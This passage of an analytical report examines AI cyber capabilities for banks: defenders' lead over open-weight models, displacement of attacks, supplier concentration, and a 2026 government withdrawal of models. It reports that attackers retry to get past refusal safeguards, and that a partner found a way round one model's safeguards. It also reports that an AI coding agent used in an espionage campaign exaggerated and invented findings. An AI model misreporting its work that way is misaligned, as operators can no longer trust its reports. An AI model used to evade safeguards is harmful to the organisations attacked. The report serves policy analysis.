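| AISI's longer simulated attacks, GLM‑5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| ECB, harder tests | Probably 7 months or more |

### Why the estimates differ

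Most of the spread comes from differences in task difficulty. A long attack requires a model to follow a plan through many steps, and a model with all the separate skills may still fail to do this. When GLM‑5.2 stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long attack. AISI also has only a few cyber ranges, so it gives more weight to the short tasks.

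The estimates are also based on past progress. AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones, and in July the closest matches were models released before Mythos. AISI cautioned that this comparison can't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the larger jumps that followed. If they do stay four to seven months behind, people could download a model comparable to GPT‑6 Astra between January and April 2027.

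Defenders' lead also depends on the harness, the software that directs a model's work. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Mythos finished. Adding a cheap harness closed the gap, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). Ranking models with a basic harness may therefore overstate defenders' lead over attackers who have built a better one. AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it hadn't tuned its setup for them.

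Most importantly for wider access, the measured lead belongs only to defenders with special access. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and other defenders don't get those versions. If a bank without special access wants to test whether an attack would work, a closed model may refuse while an open-weight model attempts the task, and the bank then has no lead for that kind of work. Admitting the bank to an access programme would give it the measured lead, though it would still need to use the extra months.

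Each new generation of models also renews the defenders' lead. By the time criminals can download an equivalent of GPT‑6 Astra, approved defenders will presumably have a better model, which will find flaws that the criminals' model misses. That gives defenders another few months, but also another list of flaws to fix. An organisation that hasn't finished the previous list by then gains less from each new model, even if the gap between the defenders' and criminals' models stays the same.

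### Whether developers shorten the lead themselves

Developers could end defenders' lead early by selling the restricted functions to everyone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had more or less done this. OpenAI limited GPT‑6 Cyber to approved security teams on 5 November, then put GPT‑6.2 on general sale on 17 November. The article said that GPT‑6.2 had the cyber capabilities OpenAI had restricted, and that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders.

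PYMNTS has a point about the underlying ability. OpenAI rates GPT‑6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI's runs on Zero Energy used a pre-release version of that model. But OpenAI didn't release the same functions to the public. Citing the model's system card, which is OpenAI's published safety assessment, Thesis9 reports that OpenAI reserves the version with fewer cyber refusals for a smaller group of approved Daybreak users, whom it continues to monitor. OpenAI also told the Guardian that the model launched with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests than the version AISI tested had. Even Daybreak Blue members get GPT‑6.2 with its standard safeguards.

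OpenAI's documents on GPT‑6 Astra describe the blocked functions in broad categories. The model should refuse "disallowed cyber assistance" to everyone. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, it should also refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the rules, GPT‑6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, up from 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

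The remaining 8.5% still matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections besides the model's refusals. It may apply stricter limits to an account that keeps asking, or remove its access. A successful attack also usually needs many answers. So refusals probably make the public model much less useful to attackers, though still of some use.

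How much general release shortens the defenders' lead therefore depends on how well attackers can defeat the safeguards, which neither the release date nor the Zero Energy result measures. A bank shouldn't assume that every criminal gained GPT‑6 Cyber's functions on 17 November. It also shouldn't count on a full four to seven months' lead over a skilled group that specialises in getting round safeguards, or over one that uses somebody else's approved account.

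### What attackers have done so far

The first well-documented case of a largely autonomous campaign involved a commercial product rather than a restricted model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the agent also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work.

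The number of known cases has grown in 2026, although there is little public information about the damage. They include the attacks on South Korean banks that CrowdStrike investigated, and a compromise at the European Commission, which confirmed that the attackers had used AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) links to a report from the same day that Canada had found unauthorised activity on a government network, apparently involving AI tools. Canadian officials warned that some services might go offline as a precaution while staff installed patches.

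The NCSC's account changed during the autumn. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but no one had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, though experts had still not seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September.

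These statements can all be true, because attackers can use AI for more of their work without exploiting more of the flaws that defenders' models have just found. The NCSC's description of the recent attacks supports this. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), none of the weaknesses was new, and the attackers' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attackers mostly gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, using cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers.

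This record is probably missing some cases. Victims have to notice an attack, work out that AI was involved and tell someone, so the most careful attackers are the least likely to appear. Investigators may also label more attacks as AI-assisted now that they are looking for signs of AI use. The rise since September is therefore better evidence of criminals adopting these tools than of how much extra harm they have caused.

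Still, the known attacks suggest that a lead in finding new flaws would have prevented few of them. When attackers exploit an old flaw that has a patch, the defenders' lead began when the patch was released, perhaps years earlier, but the victims had not installed it. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If organisations could cut h, the time they take to patch half of their remaining vulnerable systems, to twelve hours, a two-day lead would protect 94% of their systems. That is more than a seven-month lead protects when h is two months.

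## What happens to institutions without access

An organisation that can't patch within hours and has no cyber-capable model depends partly on what better-equipped organisations do. When a large bank uses a model to find a flaw in Linux and reports it, a small savings bank that runs Linux gets the maintainers' fix too. If the large bank uses the model only to close holes in its own network, the savings bank gains nothing, and criminals who give up on the large bank may try the savings bank next, a shift criminologists call displacement.

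### Ten banks and a hundred attacks

In a hypothetical example, ten banks each face ten attacks a year, and 10% succeed, so each bank suffers one successful attack a year. Five of the banks then get a cyber-capable AI model and use it to cut the success rate of attacks on their own systems to 2%.

| Situation | Successes at the five banks with a model | Successes at the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
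| Nobody has a model yet | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Five banks harden their systems, attackers don't move | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Five banks harden their systems, all attackers move | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A repair to shared software cuts every bank's rate to 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If attackers don't switch to the banks without a model, the number of successful attacks falls from ten to six and no bank is worse off. If they all switch, the total is ten again, and each bank without a model suffers two successful attacks instead of one. The shared repair is less thorough than the repairs the five banks with models made for themselves, but it leaves the fewest successful attacks overall, and attackers can't avoid it by choosing a different bank.

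Hardening never raises the total number of successful attacks here, because the attackers have only 100 attempts and never succeed more than 10% of the time. But the table counts every success equally. A theft that a large bank could absorb might close a small one, so full displacement could do more harm than the original ten successes.

### When one weak bank endangers the others

A protected bank has a reason to help its neighbours because it is connected to them, even though displacement alone gives it none. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses this kind of connection between airlines that transfer luggage to one another. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline that didn't screen it.

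In their example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 through its own bags, and screening costs 95. If the other airline screens, spending 95 is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 100. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 20% chance that it will pass on a bomb whether or not the first airline screens, so the value of screening falls to 80, below its cost. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. Both can end up not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, when both could be safe for 95 each.

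The problem is worse for computer networks because an intruder on one machine can often reach all the others, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. If ten connected banks faced the same odds and losses, protection would be worth about 13 to a bank when none of the other nine had it, 33 when four of them had it, and 100 when all nine did. If protection cost 30, no bank would want to buy it first, but once four banks had it, a fifth would want it too, and then so would the rest.

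*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) identifies the smallest group that can tip everyone else in this way, and shows that starting with that group is also the cheapest option. This supports giving a few well-chosen banks access first, provided the others can get it once they want it.

In a payment network, a false payment instruction corresponds to the bomb in the airline example. An intruder who controls a small bank's payment system can send a large bank an order with all the right credentials, and the large bank may pay it even if its own software has no flaws. Unlike the airlines in the example, though, banks can defend themselves by holding an unusual payment and telephoning the sender. Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of contamination as fixed, so their model probably understates what a careful bank gains by protecting itself.

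Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and to refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. A payment network could similarly make good security a condition of membership. But small banks without access to the AI models would be the most likely to fail to meet it, and cutting them off would hurt their customers much as an attack would. The larger members might do better to help pay for the small banks' protection.

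### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Some of the best measurements of displacement come from car theft. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, with no outward sign that it is there. Police switch it on after a theft to find the car. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) found that car theft fell sharply where Lojack was available.

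*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a study on car trackers, reports that every three trackers prevented one theft a year in central cities. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had trackers, so owners without one also benefited. Owners who bought one received less than 10% of the total benefit.

In Mexico, the same device did less to protect owners who lacked it. Ford fitted it to certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year, but thefts of the same models in states without the scheme rose by about 22 a year, nearly a fifth of the number prevented. The estimate depends on the method, and an earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro,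 2008), found that thefts in neighbouring states replaced almost all of those prevented.

Visible protection can still cut crime if nearly everyone has it. From October 1998, the EU required every new car to have an engine immobiliser, which stops thieves from starting a car without its key. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, estimated that in the Netherlands the device cut a car's risk of theft by 72%, while the risk rose by 26% for older cars without it, which thieves could often identify by model or number plate. The later journal version, *The engine immobiliser*, estimates that theft fell by 40% overall, after allowing for displacement.

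Russell Webster, who writes about crime policy, describes a British Home Office study that compared the effect of immobilisers on car crime across countries. The effect was limited while thieves could switch to older cars without immobilisers, and became pronounced once most cars had them.

The evidence on burglar alarms is weaker. Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that alarms alone reduce burglary. The dissertation *Alarming Behavior* concludes that visible alarms divert some burglars to homes without them, but that their overall effect on society is probably still positive.

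If a fifth of the successful attacks prevented at the protected banks reappeared elsewhere, as in Gonzalez-Navarro's later estimate, the total in the ten-bank example would rise from six to about 6.8. The five banks without a model would suffer about 5.8 successful attacks between them instead of five. They would be worse off, but would still suffer far fewer than the ten successful attacks they would face if every attacker moved.

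### Whether hackers behave like car thieves

Hidden trackers deter thieves partly because stealing the wrong car can lead to prison. The arrest rate was three times as high for stolen cars with Lojack as for those without, according to NBER. A criminal who attacks a well-defended bank from abroad and fails may lose only some time and the cost of running a model, so secret defences probably deter hackers less than they deter car thieves. Banks' access to models isn't very secret either, which makes the banks in Glasswing more like the Fords whose trackers were advertised.

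Hackers can also change targets more easily, since a bank in another country may be no harder to attack than one nearby. An attacker who knows one kind of banking software may struggle with another, but a model can supply some of the missing knowledge. Both points suggest more displacement than in car theft.

Protecting some banks shifts attacks to others only if attackers have to choose between them. A criminal running many copies of an AI model can attack both groups on the same night. In the theoretical model in *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017), attackers neglect one group of organisations when another becomes more attractive. This effect is strong when they focus their efforts, for instance by writing phishing messages for particular people. It should be weaker for attacks that criminals can aim at everyone with little effort.

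Models that make attacks easier to launch could nevertheless harm the excluded banks more than displacement would. If attackers could make 300 attempts on the ten banks instead of 100, still spread evenly, the five banks without a model would suffer 15 successful attacks. They would suffer only ten if all the original 100 attempts moved to them. Critics of restricted access may therefore be blaming the protected banks for harm that the extra attacks would cause anyway.

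Past cybercrime offers only hints about how often attackers switch targets. *Online Banking Fraud and Target Selection by Cybercriminals* (2014) examines Zeus, malicious software that criminals used to steal from online bank customers. Between 2009 and early 2013, the criminals kept trying new targets, but the total number of targets didn't grow. They may have been leaving better-defended banks for weaker ones, or just dropping targets that paid badly.

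Lemos (2015), in *Financial Botnets Go Beyond Banking to Hit Payroll, HR Portals*, reported that the operators of banking malware had expanded from major institutions to smaller banks and company payroll systems. They did so while police and companies were shutting down criminal networks, so better security at the large banks may have contributed little to the expansion.

According to Sophos' *Banking Botnets Persist Despite Takedowns*, which probably draws on the same research, attackers favoured targets in Asia, where banks had weaker account security. Yet more than 90% of the malware programs targeted American institutions, so weak security was not the only attraction. None of this work tracks whether attackers moved from banks that improved their defences to banks that didn't, as the car studies effectively did with thieves.

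### Small banks, councils and poorer countries

Many organisations have been fairly safe simply because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call these "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The 32% figure may understate how many businesses patch promptly, because a small firm whose laptops update themselves can be well patched without a written policy.

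Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by obscurity. Attackers can hand more of the work to a model, less skilled people can attempt attacks, and investigators will find fewer traces of the human habits that help identify a culprit. They made this forecast in August 2025, before Mythos. It fits fairly well with the NCSC's account of attacks since September 2026, in which attackers have mostly exploited old weaknesses faster and on a larger scale.

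The attack on Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, shows why access to a model may not be enough. In March 2017 the maker of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw, and the American government warned Equifax about it. Equifax's staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed an old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice the attack for 76 days.

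Years before Equifax's 2017 breach, an internal audit found eight deficiencies in the company's patching and recommended changes, including an accurate inventory of its systems, but Equifax had not made them. A model that searched its network for forgotten applications might have helped a great deal. One that found more flaws would have done little, because Equifax already knew about the flaw the attackers used and had the patch.

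The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* says smaller eurozone banks are less able than the largest ones to patch within days or hours, because they have historically relied on outside providers for their infrastructure. The ECB still holds them responsible for their contractors' security. A small bank with access to Mythos could find a flaw in its provider's system but still have to wait for the provider to fix it.

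Even if developers approved every application for access, the problem would remain for councils, school districts and small hospitals that can't run a cyber-capable model themselves.

Less is known about poorer countries. Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand Glasswing's geographical reach much further, but it didn't name the countries of its new partners. Even without joining, a finance ministry in a poor country would get repairs to the widely used software that many of those partners maintain. It would get no such help with a tax system that a local contractor wrote twenty years ago, because nobody else uses that system and nobody in Glasswing has reason to scan it.

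### Protecting those outside

If attackers can switch freely between banks, giving excluded banks access one at a time does little to protect the group. In the ten-bank example with full displacement, giving a sixth bank a model leaves all 100 attacks aimed at the other four, and ten still succeed. The total falls only when the last bank gets a model, and then it drops to two. A shared repair that halves the success rate at the five banks without a model cuts the total to five immediately. If attackers don't switch targets, each additional bank that gets a model reduces the total by only 0.8.

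Small banks could pool their access, with one team using a model on behalf of them all. The ESRB has suggested extending existing cost-sharing schemes in this way. The saving would come mainly from sharing skilled staff, because running the models has become fairly cheap. In a hypothetical case, fifty savings banks could share a security team that costs €1 million a year for €20,000 each. The team could help most if the banks used the same core software. If their systems were all different, the team would have to learn fifty separate networks, and each bank would still have to test and install its own fixes.

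A central body can also do the scanning itself. The Apache foundation's August scan is one of the more encouraging results so far because one organisation's Glasswing access served many volunteer projects, though the number of repairs is still unknown. A government could scan small banks or town councils in a similar way, but it would need their permission and, unlike a scan of public source code, a careless test of their live systems can interrupt services.

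Protection through common suppliers probably suits the smallest institutions best, because they already rely on suppliers for most of their technology. A company that runs online banking for 200 small banks can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix for all of them. The banks would need neither access to the model nor staff who know how to use it. This supports choosing software makers as partners, as Anthropic did, over a general effort to admit more banks, at least where the supplier also installs the fixes.

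OpenAI's plan to reach small hospitals and councils through security firms has the same appeal, but TechInformed warns that it shifts more of the oversight risk onto those firms. Many of them use remote-management tools to install software on their clients' machines, and an intruder who takes over such a tool can install malware the same way. TechInformed cites a 2026 report by the security company Guardz, in which abuse of these tools was the largest campaign against clients' devices and made up 26% of detections. The figure shows that criminals already exploit the tools, but it doesn't measure the share of security firms that attackers have broken into.

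There is better evidence that these approaches work for shared code than for the private systems of small institutions. For those systems, much will depend on whether the outside team can make changes as well as recommend them. Before its breach, Equifax already had an audit that listed what it needed to fix, and a savings bank with two IT staff could easily leave a list of flaws unread.

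## Whether dependence on a few AI suppliers creates a single point of failure

When many small banks get their protection from the same supplier, its failures affect all of them. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if everything that depends on it stops when it does. Whether an AI supplier is one depends largely on how banks use its model. A bank that scans its code once a month could probably manage without the model for two weeks, but a bank that uses it to sort security alerts overnight might be at risk by morning.

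### Four ways to lose a supplier

An outage, perhaps caused by a faulty update, can make a model unavailable for hours or days. A shared blind spot is harder to notice, because the model keeps working but misses the same kind of flaw or attack at every bank that uses it. Attackers who compromise a supplier can use its systems against its customers. A government or the supplier can also withdraw permission to use a working model.

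The table compares a bank that uses a model only to scan its code and systems for flaws with a bank that also uses it for daily defence (watching the network, investigating alerts and shutting out intruders).

| Failure | Bank that only scans | Bank that also runs daily defence |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Loses a tool; the next scan waits | Loses much of its monitoring until staff take over |
| Shared blind spot | Keeps the tool, but some flaws stay hidden | Keeps its monitoring, but some intruders get past it |
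| Compromised supplier | May expose its code and its list of unfixed flaws | May also let attackers switch off its defences |
| Withdrawn permission | Loses a tool, perhaps for weeks | Must replace part of its monitoring at once |

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 security alerts a day. An AI model dismisses 900 as harmless, and the bank's analysts have just enough time to investigate the other 100. If the model stops working, 900 alerts a day go unread, and the analysts don't know which to open first. A bank that used the model only to scan its software for flaws would keep every fix it had already installed, but would find further flaws somewhat later.

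Much of the published work with Mythos has been scanning for flaws. Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial sector, joined Glasswing in June to apply the models to its own systems (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). If Broadridge lost access to the models, it would have to search for flaws with weaker tools, but its clients could still trade.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes work to build Mythos 5 into security products and services that customers already use. Anthropic reasons that people who receive only a patch or an alert have less chance to misuse the model. But a bank that buys such a product from another company could depend on Mythos 5, perhaps without realising it.

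A compromised supplier could do the most damage. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a network-management program, and about 18,000 customers installed it. AI suppliers may also hold records of their customers' weaknesses. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This is a sensible protection, but an intruder might use the data to find flaws that customers had not yet fixed.

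### Twenty banks and one supplier

In a hypothetical example, twenty banks each lose their AI defence on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks fail on the same day is the sum, for k from 10 to 20, of

C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of twenty. The total is about 1.7 in 10¹⁵, so it would practically never happen. If all twenty depend on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, they all fail together three or four times a year. This is correlated failure, in which many institutions fail at once because they share a cause.

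| Arrangement | Average number of banks down | Ten or more down | All twenty down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent suppliers | 0.2 | 1.7 in 10¹⁵ days | 1 in 10⁴⁰ days |
| One supplier for all | 0.2 | 1 in 100 days | 1 in 100 days |
| Two independent suppliers, ten banks each | 0.2 | About 1 in 50 days | 1 in 10,000 days |
| Two independent suppliers for every bank, with instant switching | 0.002 | 1 in 10,000 days | 1 in 10,000 days |

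The average is the same in the first three rows, but one day when all twenty banks fail does more harm than twenty days when only one fails. If only one bank is in difficulty, its customers can use another and outside specialists are free to help. Dividing the banks between two suppliers makes it twice as common for half of them to fail together, but a hundred times less common for all of them to fail. Giving every bank both suppliers is much better if banks can switch between them successfully, which they would have to test.

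The bad days in this example occur at random, but attackers could exploit a shared blind spot whenever they liked. Suppose a model misses 10% of the methods an intruder might use to hide. An attacker who buys the same security product can test methods in private, find one that works after about ten tries, and use it against all twenty banks. If each bank's model had different weaknesses, that method would work against only about two of the other nineteen. Sharing a supplier therefore probably raises the average damage from blind spots as well as concentrating it.

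### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government order can cut customers off from an AI model within hours. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department restricted access to both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

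The letter did not explain the government's security concern in detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the conflicting accounts that followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards, that the method could give users a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

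Later tests by Anthropic itself support its account of the method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable had shown how to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rozenshtein describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

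The models returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic, as cited by Mayer Brown, described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed offline, returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this "a fragile truce".

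It is less clear when every Glasswing partner outside the United States regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its other domestic and international partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but didn't mention those partners separately.

Fable also came back with a stricter classifier. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The restored model was therefore slightly less useful to a bank's programmers than before.

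### What defenders lost

The documented harm is mostly interrupted work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses with the models built into their operations had to stop mid-task. Customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic's models wherever the company offered them. The security leaders who protested in June mainly warned about what might happen if the restrictions continued or other developers became more cautious.

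Nobody seems to have publicly traced a breach or a late patch to the withdrawal, but such harm would be hard to trace. If a bank found a flaw in July that it would otherwise have found in June, the delay would leave little sign unless an attacker had used the flaw in between.

The timing also limited the damage, because Mythos 5 was three days old and hardly anyone could have come to rely on it for daily defence. Anthropic's statement that its other models were unaffected suggests that partners kept Mythos Preview, which they had used since April. Mayer Brown, however, describes the order more broadly as covering the company's "Mythos and Fable models". BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reported that security experts had been telling operators of industrial equipment that they didn't need Mythos. A similar order might do much more harm in a few years if banks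 had replaced some of their night-shift analysts with the model.

### What happened at CrowdStrike

In July 2024, the security supplier CrowdStrike did serious damage with a mistake that it corrected in 78 minutes. Its Falcon program looks for signs of attack and runs deep inside Windows, where intruders can't easily switch it off. Early on 19 July, the company sent customers a small file of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the rules expected 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position.

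Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't start properly, so staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. At fifteen minutes each, repairing them would have taken over two million hours of work. They made up less than 1% of Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the disruption was much larger than that percentage suggests. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft.

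An AI model that runs on its supplier's computers should usually cause less disruption when it fails than CrowdStrike's Falcon did, because a bank's own machines keep working when the model stops responding. But a bank that lets a model change firewall rules or disconnect machines gives it some of Falcon's ability to cause an outage. After Falcon's failure, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Banks could reasonably ask AI suppliers for the same, and let a new version of a model control a few unimportant systems before it controls the rest.

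### The monoculture debate

The CrowdStrike outage revived an argument made in 2003 by the security specialists Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five colleagues. Their paper, *CyberInsecurity*, said that the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows was itself a security risk. Most computers ran Windows, so one malicious program could spread through most of them, just as one disease can destroy a monoculture, a field of nearly identical plants. The paper also blamed Microsoft for tying its products together, which made the software more complex and harder for customers to leave. It suggested that governments could stop any operating system from running more than half the computers in a critical industry.

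Critics pointed out that the paper's publisher, a trade group, represented some of Microsoft's competitors. Geer lost his job at @stake, a security firm that had Microsoft as a client. Marcus Ranum, who had helped develop early firewalls, wrote a rebuttal.

Diversity also has practical drawbacks. An organisation with two operating systems needs two sets of patches and staff who understand both, and the second system may give attackers another way in. If each system has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw that attackers can use, a bank that runs both has a 9.75% chance of having at least one such flaw, but only a 0.25% chance of having one in both systems. It is more likely than a bank with one system to have an intruder somewhere, but less likely to lose everything, provided it keeps the two systems well separated. Diversity therefore tends to help the financial sector as a whole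 more than it helps any single bank, which may be why banks rarely choose it.

Microsoft was on the other side of a similar argument in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint statement in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies warned that concentrating capability in a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The leading closed-model developers were not among the initial signatories. Several signatories publish open-weight models or sell the chips that run them, so commercial interest is as relevant here as it was in 2003.

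Some of the concern comes from people with less commercial interest in the issue. Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services* reports that ECB researchers found that relying too heavily on a few AI suppliers may make the financial system's operations more fragile. The business magazine Raconteur cites a Bank of England group on AI that attributed this concentration to the nature of the industry, particularly in models and computing power, where there may be few alternatives. A rule like the one Geer and his colleagues suggested could stop one developer from supplying more than half the banks, but it wouldn't create another good developer for the rest to use.

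### Access that another country controls

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the withdrawal of access in June showed how easily another country can take it away. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. Plans for ordinary supplier failure don't cover such a withdrawal, because the supplier has nothing to repair. The country that controls access can restore it selectively, and may ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

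Attackers can still download open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while attackers keep tools that are nearly as good. Woodward and Rogoyski say this is mainly a future danger, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

They considered the objection that controls on models are futile because the technology spreads anyway. They replied that controls may fail slowly, and a country without the best models could suffer real harm in the meantime. They also considered the objection that AI's cyber abilities may stop improving, which would make an older model good enough for longer. They thought it unwise to plan on this, and the Zero Energy results have since made it look less likely.

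The June order may have been an aberration. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a power once they have tried it, and point to the new American process for reviewing models before release. They are probably right that the power will remain attractive, but one case is little evidence of how often governments will use it. The order also lasted less than three weeks, partly because a long ban would have hurt American companies.

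### The export controls on encryption

Governments have tried to control the spread of security software before. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order with American policy for much of the 1990s, when the law treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon and limited its export. American companies often sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. By the middle of the decade, a group of ordinary computers could try them all in days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

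US export controls on strong encryption failed because people abroad could get it from academic publications and open-source software. Industry also lobbied against the controls, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weaker encryption made to comply with the controls, which by then was easy to break.

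This history is a good guide to controls on open-weight models, which people can copy in much the same way, but a poor guide to controls on Mythos, which customers use on computers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Rozenshtein notes that the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, never leave those servers when customers use it. The American government could therefore impose its controls in June by sending one company a letter, without having to stop copies from spreading.

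Satellite navigation, another of Woodward and Rogoyski's comparisons, is closer to Mythos. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Full independence is less realistic for most countries with AI, because they would have to keep paying to replace their models as better ones appeared.

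### Several suppliers and fallback models

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They also recommend practising switching between them, so that losing one weakens an organisation's defence without removing it. The American government gives its national-security agencies similar advice.

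A second American supplier would have helped in June, because the order did not cover OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. But OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT‑5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A bank with contracts at both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had two suppliers of older models, but possibly no access to either company's newest one.

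In the twenty-bank example, suppose two suppliers each fail on 1% of days, including 0.2% of days when both fail because of a government order or a shared cloud provider. A bank that can switch between them then has neither available on about 0.21% of days. That is roughly twenty times as often as if their failures were independent, but still only about a fifth as often as with one supplier. Adding a Chinese supplier would remove some of the shared political risk, but China could also restrict its companies' models, and many banks would be unwilling to send their code to a Chinese company.

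A bank that loses access to its best AI model can still do much of its daily defence with a weaker one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that sorting logs, reviewing code and prioritising patches often don't require the best model. Daily defence is also where the bank most urgently needs a replacement. It needs the best model to find difficult flaws, but that search can usually wait a few weeks, unless someone with a much better model is already attacking the bank, in which case the delay would be disastrous.

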